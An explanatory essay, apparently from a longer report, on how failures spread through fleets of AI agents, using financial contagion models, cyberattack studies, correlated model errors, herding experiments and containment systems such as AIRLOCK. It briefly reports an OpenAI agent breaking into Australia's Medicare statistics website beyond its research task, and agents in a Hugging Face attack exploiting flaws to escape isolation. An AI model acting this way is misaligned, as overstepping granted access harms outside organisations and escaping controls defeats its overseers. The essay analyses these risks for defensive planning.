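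Bardoscia and colleagues applied their rule to 183 listed European banks from 2008 to 2013. They knew only how much each bank had lent and borrowed in total, so they generated 100 plausible networks that matched those totals. When they cut the value of every bank's outside assets by 0.5 per cent, the network multiplied the resulting losses by about three in normal periods and about six during the crisis. The losses were 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as under the original method. The banks that could do the most damage were also the most exposed to damage from others.

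Threshold models fitted to real networks usually show little contagion, while DebtRank shows losses multiplying several times, so the choice of model can matter more than the data. For a deployment, the choice should depend on how the agents behave when they are short of something they need. DebtRank suits agents that become slower or less accurate as their inputs get worse, but it fits poorly when an agent has a backlog to work through. A loan to a weakened bank loses value today because people expect trouble later, but a dispatch agent that has used up half its backlog still dispatches every lorry. The example above therefore measures lost output, whereas the original DebtRank measures lost capital. An operator who counted the used share of each backlog as lost work, and passed it on through the model, would predict disruption that would not happen.

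### Why dense connections help until they don't

Acemoglu and colleagues found that the safest pattern of debts between banks depends on the size of the shock. They compared networks that differ only in this pattern, with every bank having the same total debts. For small shocks, the safest network is the complete one, in which every bank owes the same amount to every other, and the most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes all its debt to one neighbour. For large shocks, the complete network is as fragile as the ring, and a system of weakly connected groups is safer than either.

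A loss at one bank brings down all the others when it exceeds the spare cash in the whole system. Suppose ten banks would each have 5 left after paying their depositors, for a total of 50, and their debts to one another are large enough to pass on any loss. If one bank loses 40, it absorbs 5 and passes the other 35 to its nine creditors, which lose about 3.9 each and survive. If it loses 60, each of the nine has to absorb about 6.1, and all ten banks fail.

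If the ten banks are split into two separate groups of five, the loss of 40 leaves 35 that only four creditors must share, nearly 9 each. The whole group fails, although the larger network would have survived the same loss. The loss of 60 also makes that group fail, but it doesn't affect the other five banks.

The loss is 60 whether or not the network is split. The ten connected banks would absorb 50 of it between them and leave 10 for depositors, while the group of five absorbs only 25 and leaves 35 for its depositors. Acemoglu and colleagues present this as the reason weak connections protect the rest of the system. In a deployment, isolating one part likewise protects the others partly by leaving more of the harm with that part's own customers.

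Shared spare capacity behaves in much the same way. Suppose the freight company's booking agents work in six teams that each handle 100 bookings an hour and can handle up to 120, and any team can take over another's work. If one team stops, the other five can each take on the extra 20 bookings. If two stop, the remaining four would each need to take on 50 more, and if overload makes a team crash, all six will soon be down. If the teams were split into two separate groups of three, losing two teams in the same group would leave half the company's capacity intact, but losing just one team would bring down its whole group.

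This reversal depends on the crash. In earlier work on manufacturing supply chains, Acemoglu and colleagues found that when losses pass on in simple proportion, a ring is as stable as any other network in which all members have equal links. Density matters in banking because a bank that defaults has a sudden effect out of proportion to its shortfall. The same goes for agents. If an overloaded booking team did 120 bookings an hour and turned the rest away, the company would lose only 120 bookings an hour after the loss of two teams, instead of 600. So before redrawing its network, a company should find out what its agents do when they have too much work, because changing that may be cheaper.

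The size of the dependencies matters as well as their pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that increasing every debt between banks by the same factor makes any such network more fragile, if the banks' cash stays the same. A company does something similar when it keeps the same links between its systems but routes more work along each one. Acemoglu and colleagues also warn against using popular measures of network centrality to identify the most dangerous bank. When shocks are large, the most dangerous bank is the one closest to all the others on a measure that takes the amounts of debt into account.

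### What does not carry over from finance

Because money can't be copied, the first loss limits the total in a clearing model unless failure itself wastes something. A shortfall of 40 can't become a shortfall of 400, however long the chain of debts. The harm from a bad instruction has no such limit, since the instruction can be copied, and a clearing model would wrongly show that harm shrinking as it spread.

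Money is also interchangeable, and work often isn't. A bank that receives 90 per cent of the money it expects can use it to pay any debt. A dispatch agent needs a booking, a lorry and, for exports, a customs document. If the customs broker stops, the agent can't make up for it with extra bookings. For essential inputs, the sum in the clearing rule has to become another minimum:

*output = min(work owed, supply of each essential input)*

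When customs documents are at zero, the dispatch agents can export nothing, even with bookings and lorries at 100 per cent. Adding up the inputs would suggest that the agents still have two-thirds of what they need. Estimates made this way will understate losses, most of all for agents that combine work from many sources.

Buffers have the same problem. A bank can use its capital to absorb any loss, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that an organisation can't use its capacity for human review to undo actions. The freight company's backups don't help when the lorries are full. Combining all its buffers into one "resilience" figure would hide the types of harm for which it has no buffer.

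Some differences favour the operator. A bank in default has to share what it has among creditors of equal rank, but a dispatch agent that is short of bookings can load medicines before furniture. The operator also chooses the shock, whereas a regulator has to guess which bank will fail. The freight company can run the calculation for revoking a credential, pausing an agent and taking a database offline, then choose the option that does the least harm.

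The amounts are harder to find than in banking, where a loan has a contract with a figure in it. Few companies have recorded how much work one agent loses when another slows by a tenth. Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is estimating their models' parameters from records of deployed agents. Evidence of how large these losses can be has to come from attacks on ordinary companies and banks.

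### A cyberattack estimated in advance

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) estimates what would happen if a cyberattack stopped one of the five most active US banks from sending payments for a day. It uses payment records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers between banks. In the scenario, the attacked bank can still receive money, and other banks keep paying it as usual, get nothing back and run short. The paper counts another bank as impaired if this leaves its reserves far below their normal level.

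On average, an attack on one of the five banks impaired 38 per cent of the rest of the network, measured by assets, and on some days it impaired more. This estimate assumes that the other banks carry on as normal. When the researchers let banks hold back their own payments in response to the uncertainty, the payments that weren't made came to more than two and a half times the country's daily economic output. That total measures disruption rather than money lost, since most of those payments would presumably go through once the attacked bank recovered.

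An attack that started with interruptions at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could also impair a significant part of the system. Outside suppliers added further risk by connecting banks that had no other relationship.

A paused agent can cause trouble by the same mechanism. If an operator halts a booking agent but leaves its inbox open, quoting agents will keep sending it orders and treat them as done, while the orders sit in the queue until the pause ends. If the inbox refuses new work, the senders find out at once and can go elsewhere. Agents can also react defensively, as in the banking study. If they respond to a slow service by ordering twice as much as they need or holding on to shared resources, they can turn a local shortage into a general one. An estimate that assumes fixed behaviour will miss this effect, which was the larger one in the banking study.

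### A cyberattack measured afterwards

The malware NotPetya spread around the world in June 2017 from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It disabled computers at many large companies, including the shipping firm Maersk. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) measured what the attack cost companies whose computers NotPetya did not infect.

"Pirates without Borders" compared the change in profits at customers of the firms that NotPetya hit with the change at similar firms that had no such supplier. The customers lost about $7.3 billion in profits, roughly four times the $1.8 billion that the directly hit firms reported. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost more, while those with cash or available credit lines coped better. Afterwards, affected customers were more likely to drop the supplier that had been hit and find new ones.

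The fourfold figure may somewhat overstate the loss to the whole economy, because some of the comparison firms may have won business from the struggling customers. The figure would then include those gains as further losses to the customers. It also comes from a single, very destructive attack on firms that many others relied on, so a company can't reliably estimate the total loss by multiplying its own losses by four.

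The fourfold increase only seems to contradict the clearing model, in which losses don't grow without some further waste. The customers didn't simply inherit their suppliers' losses, because they lost a service worth far more to them than its price. When a shipping company can't deliver, it loses the freight charge, while its customer may lose the sale of everything in the container.

The same gap can appear inside the freight company's calculation. If an outage makes 1,380 deliveries late, the company's accounts will show refunded delivery fees. When a late part stops a recipient's production line, the fee is a trivial share of the harm. An estimate of the blast radius has to value each missing service by what the recipient loses, and the company will have to ask the recipients of the most critical deliveries what that loss is.

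## Failures that strike many agents at once

Two agents can fail together even if harm can't pass between them, because each may contain a copy of the same faulty part. Suppose the freight company's developers gave all 20 booking agents the same prompt template, a block of standing instructions that included an instruction to read dates with the day first. An American customer then sends orders for 12/04, meaning 4 December, and every agent that handles one books a lorry for 12 April. No agent has misled another, and a reach calculation that starts from any one of them would leave out the rest.

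A map of links can show a shared service, such as the package repository, as one node, but it doesn't show that separate agents hold copies of the same template or library. A company can find these shared exposures by listing each agent's model and version, prompt template, libraries and suppliers, and looking for repeated entries. Nagaraj and Lee recommend keeping this information in the register of agents. Two agents with the same autonomy and blast radius are safer together if they run on different models.

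### Why more agents do not dilute a shared failure

When agents fail independently, a large fleet has a fairly predictable average loss, because a few agents fail in any month and most don't. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a shared failure removes this benefit. Let *p* be the chance of the shared failure, *M* its cost per agent, *μ* the average loss from agents' own separate failures, and *w* the share of cases that count as the worst. If *p* is no larger than *w*, then as the fleet grows, the average loss per agent in the worst cases tends to

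*M × p / w + μ*

Across all cases, the average is only *M × p + μ*. The number of agents appears in neither expression.

If we ignore *μ* and a shared failure has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, it occurs in half of the worst 1 per cent of cases. The loss per agent is *M* in that half and zero in the rest, so the average over the worst 1 per cent is *M*/2. Risk managers call this average the expected shortfall. Here it is 100 times the expected loss of 0.005*M*.

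The table compares this with a fleet in which each agent has its own separate 0.5 per cent chance of losing *M*:

| Loss per agent | 120 agents | 1,200 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all cases | 0.005M | 0.005M |
| Worst 1 per cent, separate failures | 0.028M | 0.011M |
| Worst 1 per cent, one shared failure | 0.5M | 0.5M |

For the freight company's 120 agents, the worst 1 per cent of cases cost about 3.4M in total if failures are separate and 60M if they are shared.

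Nagaraj and Lee also calculated how much cover each of their simulated customer-service agents would need against a one-in-a-hundred financial loss, excluding irreversible losses. An agent on its own needed $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needed $153, compared with an expected loss of $59. In a fleet of 256 agents on one model, the figure levelled off at $782 each, about five times as much as for independent agents. The larger fleet still reduced the cover each agent needed, because agents on the same model shared only part of their risk. All the parameters are illustrative, so the fivefold difference is not an estimate for any real fleet.

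The chance of a shared failure is the hardest number to estimate, since a company may never have seen one. After two years without a fleet-wide failure, a company can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a chance above about 12 per cent a month. The true chance could still be the 0.5 per cent in the example or 20 times that. Nagaraj and Lee suggest assuming a range of values and checking how much the answer changes.

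### How often different models make the same mistake

A company that runs its agents on two models needs to know how often both fail on the same task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

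Using models from different companies made their errors only slightly less similar. After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies did, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and about 7 in the larger one. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A company that wants a second model with different weaknesses may therefore have to accept a less accurate one.

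Shared errors also weaken checks by other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. If the freight company uses a second model to review its invoices, the review will tend to miss errors that both models make.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even closer match in forecasting. On 568 resolved yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would distort the comparison. Forecasters also tend to err together when something surprising happens, even if they have nothing else in common.

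*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. In Kim and colleagues' test, some wrong answers were presumably more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would have agreed more than a third of the time. The objection matters for explaining why models agree, but much less for an operator. If two models misread the same delivery note, the parcel goes astray whether the cause was similar training or a confusing note.

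An operator cannot put any of these figures directly into the formula. The 60 per cent applies only when both models are wrong, but the formula uses the chance that the second model fails given that the first has. The best way to find this chance is to run both models on the company's own past tasks. If each gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong, independent errors would overlap on two or three tasks. An overlap of 25 would mean that half of each model's errors are shared.

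Deliberate attacks need a separate test, because an attacker can look for an input that works on both models. Nagaraj and Lee expect an exploit written for one piece of software to fail often against another. They see less reason to expect a persuasive message to fail on a second model, because an attacker writes it for a task and not for a particular model. The earlier experiments on spreading instructions gave mixed evidence. One model refused to pass on the kind of text that spread among others, but attackers could tailor an instruction to each model with so little effort that a second model would barely delay a determined attacker. An operator can measure transfer by trying every attack that works on one model against the other, then making a limited effort to adapt the ones that fail.

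### Agents that imitate one another

Agents on different models might still fail together if they copy each other. Nagaraj and Lee model an agent whose harm is its own contribution plus a fraction *λ* of the average harm of its peers. If all the agents behave this way, then

*average harm = average own contribution / (1 − λ)*

Imitation raises the average by 11 per cent when *λ* is 0.1 and multiplies it by 2.5 when *λ* is 0.6. A constant *λ* enlarges the effect of any shared failure but doesn't create one. If the agents' own failures are separate, they still average out across a large fleet, though at a higher level.

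If agents imitate one another more under stress, for example when they have little time or poor evidence, harm rises across the whole fleet at once, even if every agent runs on a different model. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, stress occurs 3 per cent of the time and raises the imitation parameter *λ* from 0.1 to 0.6. The average harm in the worst 5 per cent of cases is nearly 70 per cent above the overall average, and adding agents doesn't reduce this excess. Splitting the fleet into groups that don't respond to one another reduces it only if stress strikes the groups at different times, and even then the excess falls slowly as the number of groups grows. With 16 groups, about a fifth of it remains.

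The agents in this example do share the stressful conditions. The argument shows only that using different models would not be a complete remedy, and it depends on imitation increasing under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture.

The experiments give different results even on how much agents imitate in ordinary conditions. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a trading experiment previously run with 32 finance professionals, replacing them with four AI models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each trader sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal about whether an asset is worth 100 or nothing. The signal is right 70 per cent of the time. The models followed their own signal in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals.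 They ignored that signal in favour of what the trading history suggested in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals, and even then they traded against the crowd.

That independence depended on the instructions. After Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would pay, the models followed it in 47 per cent of decisions in one version of the experiment. Doing so would have paid in 82 per cent of them. A company that tunes its agents to maximise profit could therefore make them more alike without intending to.

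In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, read the lyrics of four and decided which to recommend. Some could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing these counts shifted agents' choices away from those that agents of the same model made independently, and the shift was about four to nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people. The comparison is rough because the people had listened to the songs. Models that reason in writing before they answer were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

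Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A trader in Hansen and Lee's experiment has a signal of known accuracy, so it can easily calculate what the asset is worth. An agent choosing from a list of song titles has little information except other agents' choices. If so, an agent at the freight company would be more likely to imitate others when judging whether a new carrier is reliable than when looking up a price.

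Agents can also fail together without copying anyone. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all running the same model. The depositors couldn't communicate or see one another's decisions. They saw only the bank's overall finances, one round late. The bank would have survived if they had stayed, but it failed in 77 per cent of runs, because each withdrawal weakened the finances that the others saw. Letting depositors form a coalition and commit to staying cut the failure rate to 26 per cent. Since each run used a single model, the experiment can't show how much of the problem came from the shared model and how much from the situation.

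The nearest evidence on stress comes from *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which showed 12 open-weight models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13 per cent of the time, and they did so more often on tasks they found harder. But the study tested hard questions rather than emergencies, and the peers' answers were fixed in advance, so no feedback could develop.

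Nagaraj and Lee propose testing the conjecture properly by repeating the trading experiment with less time, worse signals or a larger penalty for being wrong alone. The agents would also need to run on a mix of models, because Hashemi and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both used only one model at a time. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, reports that none of the studies it reviewed had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

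### When the intervention is the shared failure

An act meant to protect many systems can make them all fail at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its software on customers' Windows computers. The file was meant to help the software detect new kinds of attack, but it crashed about 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The crashes hit airlines, hospitals and banks, which had little in common except the supplier. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500 million.

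CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed kept crashing at each restart, before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. An operator who sends an emergency filter or new instructions to every agent at once takes the same risk. The risk is greatest when the update could disable the channel for sending a correction.

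Withdrawing a model disrupts all the agents that depend on it at once, even when the model works perfectly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the order gave no details. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that access had returned and that the government had never explained the controls.

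Customers lost both models for 19 days, with no chance to prepare. They could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't affect. The order came only three days after the launch (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), which probably limited the damage. Most customers would still have had working agents on an older model and could have gone back to them. If the order had come a year later, after companies had rewritten their prompts and retired the older versions, it would have been much more disruptive.

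The freight company has far less time than 19 days. If its only model disappeared, the dispatch agents would stop along with the booking agents, so the backlog of bookings would be no use unless people took over. The loads waiting at the carrier's depot would last only an hour and 40 minutes. A fallback model therefore has to be ready before the withdrawal, with the prompts and tools already tested on it. A fallback from the same supplier would have been enough in June 2026, but not if the supplier itself had stopped serving customers.

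### What a second model buys

Suppose the freight company divides its 120 agents equally among several models, each with its own separate 0.5 per cent chance of failing. The average loss over all cases stays at 0.005M per agent, but the worst cases change:

| Models | Chance that at least one fails | Loss per agent, worst 1 per cent | Loss per agent, worst 0.1 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
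| 1 | 0.5% | 0.50M | M |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.50M | 0.51M |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.25M | 0.29M |

With two models, a shared failure disables half as many agents but happens twice as often, so the average loss over the worst 1 per cent of cases doesn't improve. The benefit is in the worst 0.1 per cent, where the company now usually keeps half its agents. The second model is worthwhile if losing all the agents would be much more than twice as bad as losing half, for example because half of them could keep medicines moving. If the harm is proportional to the number of agents lost, the company has mainly exchanged a rare large failure for more frequent smaller ones.

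Shared weaknesses reduce the benefit of using two models. If each model fails 0.5 per cent of the time and half of those failures also affect the other, both fail together 0.25 per cent of the time. The worst 0.1 per cent of cases are then as bad as with a single model.

In one case in their experiment, Hansen and Lee reversed the usual colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, although the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. A fleet running only the older model would have failed completely, while a mixed fleet would have kept the agents that ran on the newer one. Both models came from the same company, so models from one supplier can have different weaknesses.

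Using a second model adds work and risk whether or not anything fails. The company has to test every prompt, tool and update on each model, and staff have to learn how each model fails. Another supplier may also receive customer data, which adds links to the map. If the second model makes more everyday mistakes, the company will be accepting some harm every week to protect against a rare event.

Mixing models can make agents either less or more likely to copy each other's errors. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models followed a wrong majority 16 per cent of the time when the majority came from their own model family and 7 per cent when it came from another. But across several ways of dividing the peers into groups, a correct answer from a single outsider raised conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group from about 17 to 21 per cent. Most of these effects disappeared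 when the models reasoned before answering. A company that adds one reviewer on a different model should therefore check that the other agents take its corrections into account.

A cheaper option is to run every agent on one model and keep a tested standby. The standby helps with a withdrawal or an outage, which everyone notices, but not with a subtle error, because the company has no reason to switch until someone discovers it. The freight company could combine the two approaches by running most agents on one model and a small share of each type on another, and comparing their work. The comparison would reveal errors that only one model makes, and regular use would keep the standby in working order.

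Under either arrangement, all 120 agents would still use one package repository and one customer database, and the booking agents would still misread 12/04 if developers copied the same template to both models. The company has to review each common exposure on its list separately, because a second model helps only with failures of the first model.

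## Stopping the spread after it has begun

Most of the estimates so far are for failures that nobody stops. In practice someone eventually stops the failure, and the harm depends on how long that takes. The delay is the time it takes to notice the problem, understand it, decide on a response and carry it out.

When harm copies itself, each delay multiplies the damage. If the number of affected tasks doubles at a steady pace, then

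*affected tasks = tasks affected at the start × 2^(response time / doubling time)*

Suppose one task goes wrong and the number affected doubles every 30 minutes:

| Stage | Time taken | Multiplies the number by | Affected tasks at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 60 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| Understand | 90 minutes | 8 | 32 |
| Decide | 30 minutes | 2 | 64 |
| Act | 30 minutes | 2 | 128 |

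Saving half an hour at any stage halves the total, so an operator may as well start with the stage that is easiest to shorten. An operator who stops everything can skip the stage of working out which tasks are affected, which would bring the total to 16.

The doubling time depends on the branching ratio and on how quickly each agent passes the harm on. At the freight company's ratio of 1.2, the number of newly affected agents doubles about every 3.8 steps. That is 38 minutes if a step takes ten minutes, but nearly four days if agents read one another's files only once a day.

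A long time can pass between noticing something and understanding it, as happened with OpenAI and its agents' message board. Acting can also take longer than it should, because a command to stop may have no effect. Zhan and colleagues reviewed the controls in seven systems for running or connecting agents. Under the Model Context Protocol, a program may ignore a cancellation it receives. A2A, Google's protocol for agents that give one another tasks, guarantees only an attempt to cancel.

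### Eighty-eight days in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released.

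OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the message about 36 hours later and confirmed on 15 September that the site had a security hole. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

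The agency confirmed the security hole 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took at most 54 days to notice the break-in and at least 29 more to tell the agency, which took another five to confirm the hole. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government has found no sign that the agent accessed personal information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept its access. Faster notification might therefore have changed little about what this agent did. But the hole stayed open in the meantime, and it let anyone run commands on the server without a password.

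The agent's run had presumably ended long before anyone noticed, so the remaining task was to repair the site, which only Services Australia could do. When harm crosses into another organisation, the response time has to run until whoever can close the opening has closed it, including any time a warning waits in an inbox.

### Why stopping the faulty agent is not enough

Zhan and colleagues studied the same race on a scale of seconds. In their smart-home service, a planner writes a schedule for the devices when the service starts. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and switches a desk lamp when asked. It keeps what it reads in a memory that affects every later request. A third agent switches two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule.

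The researchers put an error in the schedule. In the late-alert version, they raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then the error had affected 15 of 81 tasks, and 7 faulty lamp commands had gone through. There was still time to prevent another 13 faulty commands, the first of which was due 7.6 seconds later.

Blocking the schedule at that point prevented none of the 13, because the assistant had already read it. Cutting the planner's outgoing links, as an earlier system called G-Safeguard does, still let 11 through. Clearing the queue of pending commands would not have helped much either, because only one of 76 preventable actions was already queued when the alert came. Agents that had read the faulty data would produce the rest later.

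Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also stopped the third agent, which was working correctly. Shutting down the planner's team let the third agent keep working but left users without the assistant.

When the alert came early, before the assistant had read anything, blocking the schedule worked best. The lamp received no faulty commands, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct. Problems begin once something has read the schedule.

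### Tracing who read the faulty output

AIRLOCK, the researchers' own system, depends on a record it builds before anything goes wrong. Agents can contact one another and operate devices only through a program on their machine, which logs what each agent read, wrote and did, and in what order.

When an alert identifies a faulty output, AIRLOCK follows the log forward. It marks every task that read the output, then every task that read something those tasks produced afterwards, and so on. In its simpler setting, full quarantine, it pauses all the marked tasks and blocks their outputs.

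The more selective setting has several kinds of switch, such as pausing a task, holding one message or revoking one permission. Each switch has a rough estimate of how much healthy work it would stop. AIRLOCK chooses the set of switches with the lowest total estimate that leaves no path from the affected tasks to any action the operator has chosen to protect. Mathematicians call such a set a minimum cut. Finding one is intractable in general, because one switch can close many paths at once, but it is quick when the switches at each agent are nested, so that pausing an agent also does everything that blocking its messages would do.

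A switch counts towards the cut only if it can work in time:

*time now + planning time + time for the switch to take effect < earliest time of the action*

The researchers allowed 0.05 seconds for planning and 0.4 seconds for the switch, so a switch could work only against actions at least 0.45 seconds away.

Suppose three of the freight company's quoting agents have read a wrong fuel surcharge and send their quotes to one invoice agent that also serves many healthy agents. Pausing the invoice agent would delay everyone's invoices, and pausing the three quoting agents would stop their other work. Holding only the messages from those three to the invoice agent disrupts almost nothing else. But if one of the messages will arrive in 0.2 seconds, it will get through before the hold takes effect, and the company will also have to hold the resulting invoice.

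Faulty work keeps moving while the system calculates, so when time is short, AIRLOCK first holds more work than it needs to. It releases the extra work once every machine has confirmed its switches and delivered its log up to that point, which took 0.18 seconds in the median run.

The main comparison of strategies used 54 runs of workflows with seven agents each:

| Response | Runs with no faulty protected action after the alert | Healthy work kept, median |
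| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's outgoing links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Stop every task downstream of the fault | 54 | 38% |
| AIRLOCK, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK, cheapest cut | 54 | 100% |

Existing commercial tools did no better than the simple responses. Cancelling the faulty agent through A2A prevented all further faulty actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented them in all 42, but saved none of the work that was at risk. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can return a workflow to an earlier point and run it again. This worked in all 18 runs, but it repeated 25 external actions, which would be serious if any of them were payments.

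Most of AIRLOCK's advantage seems to come from the log. A simpler version that traced the fault and held affected outputs, without pausing tasks or calculating a cut, also succeeded in all 54 runs and kept 94 per cent of healthy work. Across matched runs, the calculated cut kept only about 4 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could be chance. The cut clearly helped when every affected task kept launching new ones, where it kept all the healthy work and full quarantine kept 54 per cent. The timing rule changed the result in only one of 12 runs, with an artificial delay of four seconds.

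The researchers report 1,832 runs on their test machines, 24,266 simulation records and 161 runs with AI models controlling real lamps. The controlled comparisons used scripted workers, so the 161 runs are the best evidence on real agents. In the runs with a fault, a false booking appeared in a meeting-room calendar, and every model that read it treated it as real. With AIRLOCK, no wrong lamp command or announcement followed the alert. When the false booking reached the main planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the least disruptive cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

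Keeping an agent running is less useful when its memory is already corrupted. In the smart-home service with the late alert, the minimum cut protected the lamp but not the assistant's answers, which the researchers had chosen to leave unprotected. The assistant gave about 33 wrong answers per run and no correct ones, the same as if nothing had been done. Full quarantine prevented the wrong answers by silencing the assistant, which was no better than stopping the planner's team.

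### What AIRLOCK takes for granted

AIRLOCK speeds up deciding and acting, but mostly relies on others to detect and diagnose the fault. In the main comparisons, the researchers supplied an alert that correctly named the fault's source. AIRLOCK can raise its own alerts when an agent exceeds its permissions or limits, and it did so in 35 of 36 test runs, but these alerts would miss an error such as a wrong date in a calendar, which exceeds no limit.

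In 36 test runs, the alert identified only a symptom. AIRLOCK and its simpler versions started from the task that showed the symptom and ranked the true source second on the list of suspects every time. This was enough to contain the harm in 27 runs. The other nine all used a workflow in which the fault lay in the original plan, and harm escaped through branches that the symptom didn't lead to.

The guarantee also assumes that every action passes through the controlled programs and that agents don't adapt to evade them. Zhan and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example of the problem, but the agents in that attack exploited software flaws to escape their isolation, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. AIRLOCK suits agents that spread mistakes or follow a malicious instruction without trying to defeat the controls.

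The prototype is also too small for the freight company. In a test with 63 agents, the logs reached the central program too slowly, typically 50 to 90 seconds late with the most separate sites. Faulty actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. The system correctly detected that it lacked the information to declare the fault contained, and it released nothing early. The researchers' simulation had predicted success for the version with 32 sites because it assumed that logs arrive instantly.

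### The harm that stopping does

A stop can keep causing disruption after it ends. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a fault in the US Federal Aviation Administration's network that led to a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November 2026. The halt lasted just over four hours, but airlines kept cancelling and delaying flights as they recovered. Within a week, outages also hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by an attack.

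Hurried repairs played a part in at least one failure. The NSA's internal network for classified messages failed on 17 November, causing three days of disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to security updates for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Some systems did not restart properly after the update. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported on the second day that it was unknown whether AI had found the flaw involved here.

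Once the network was working again, the agency still staggered its staff's arrivals, because logging in strained the network more than anything else. A company that restarts 120 agents at once, each with two hours of waiting work, could cause the same kind of overload. Estimates of the disruption from a stop should therefore account for a gradual restart.

The fixes carry risk because there are so many of them. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams lack time to test every update fully because attackers can exploit known flaws. He compared the disruption to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is better than letting the bridge collapse. This is a fair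 defence of patching in general, but it doesn't settle how long to test a particular patch.

The freight company can use a short calculation to decide whether to test a correction before releasing it. Suppose it has corrected the template that made its 20 booking agents misread 12/04. If released untested, the correction has a 10 per cent chance of stopping all 20 agents for four hours, which would delay 2,400 bookings. An hour of testing would reduce that chance to 2 per cent and so prevent 192 delayed bookings on average. If a wrong booking and a delayed one are equally bad, testing is worthwhile as long as the fault causes fewer than 192 wrong bookings during that hour. Holding only the orders with ambiguous dates would make waiting much less harmful.

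A fix can also fail long after the emergency. Microsoft traced its outage of 11 November partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. An estimate that covers only the day of the intervention would leave out such later damage.

Companies could save time by letting AI agents respond to incidents themselves. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that this will work in many cases and then go badly wrong in one the agents can't handle. The agents would make the problem worse before any person got involved, and people would then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents had done. No documented case supports this prediction. A company could reduce the risk by limiting automated responders to temporary holds, which a person can lift if they are mistaken.

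### Blast radius as a curve

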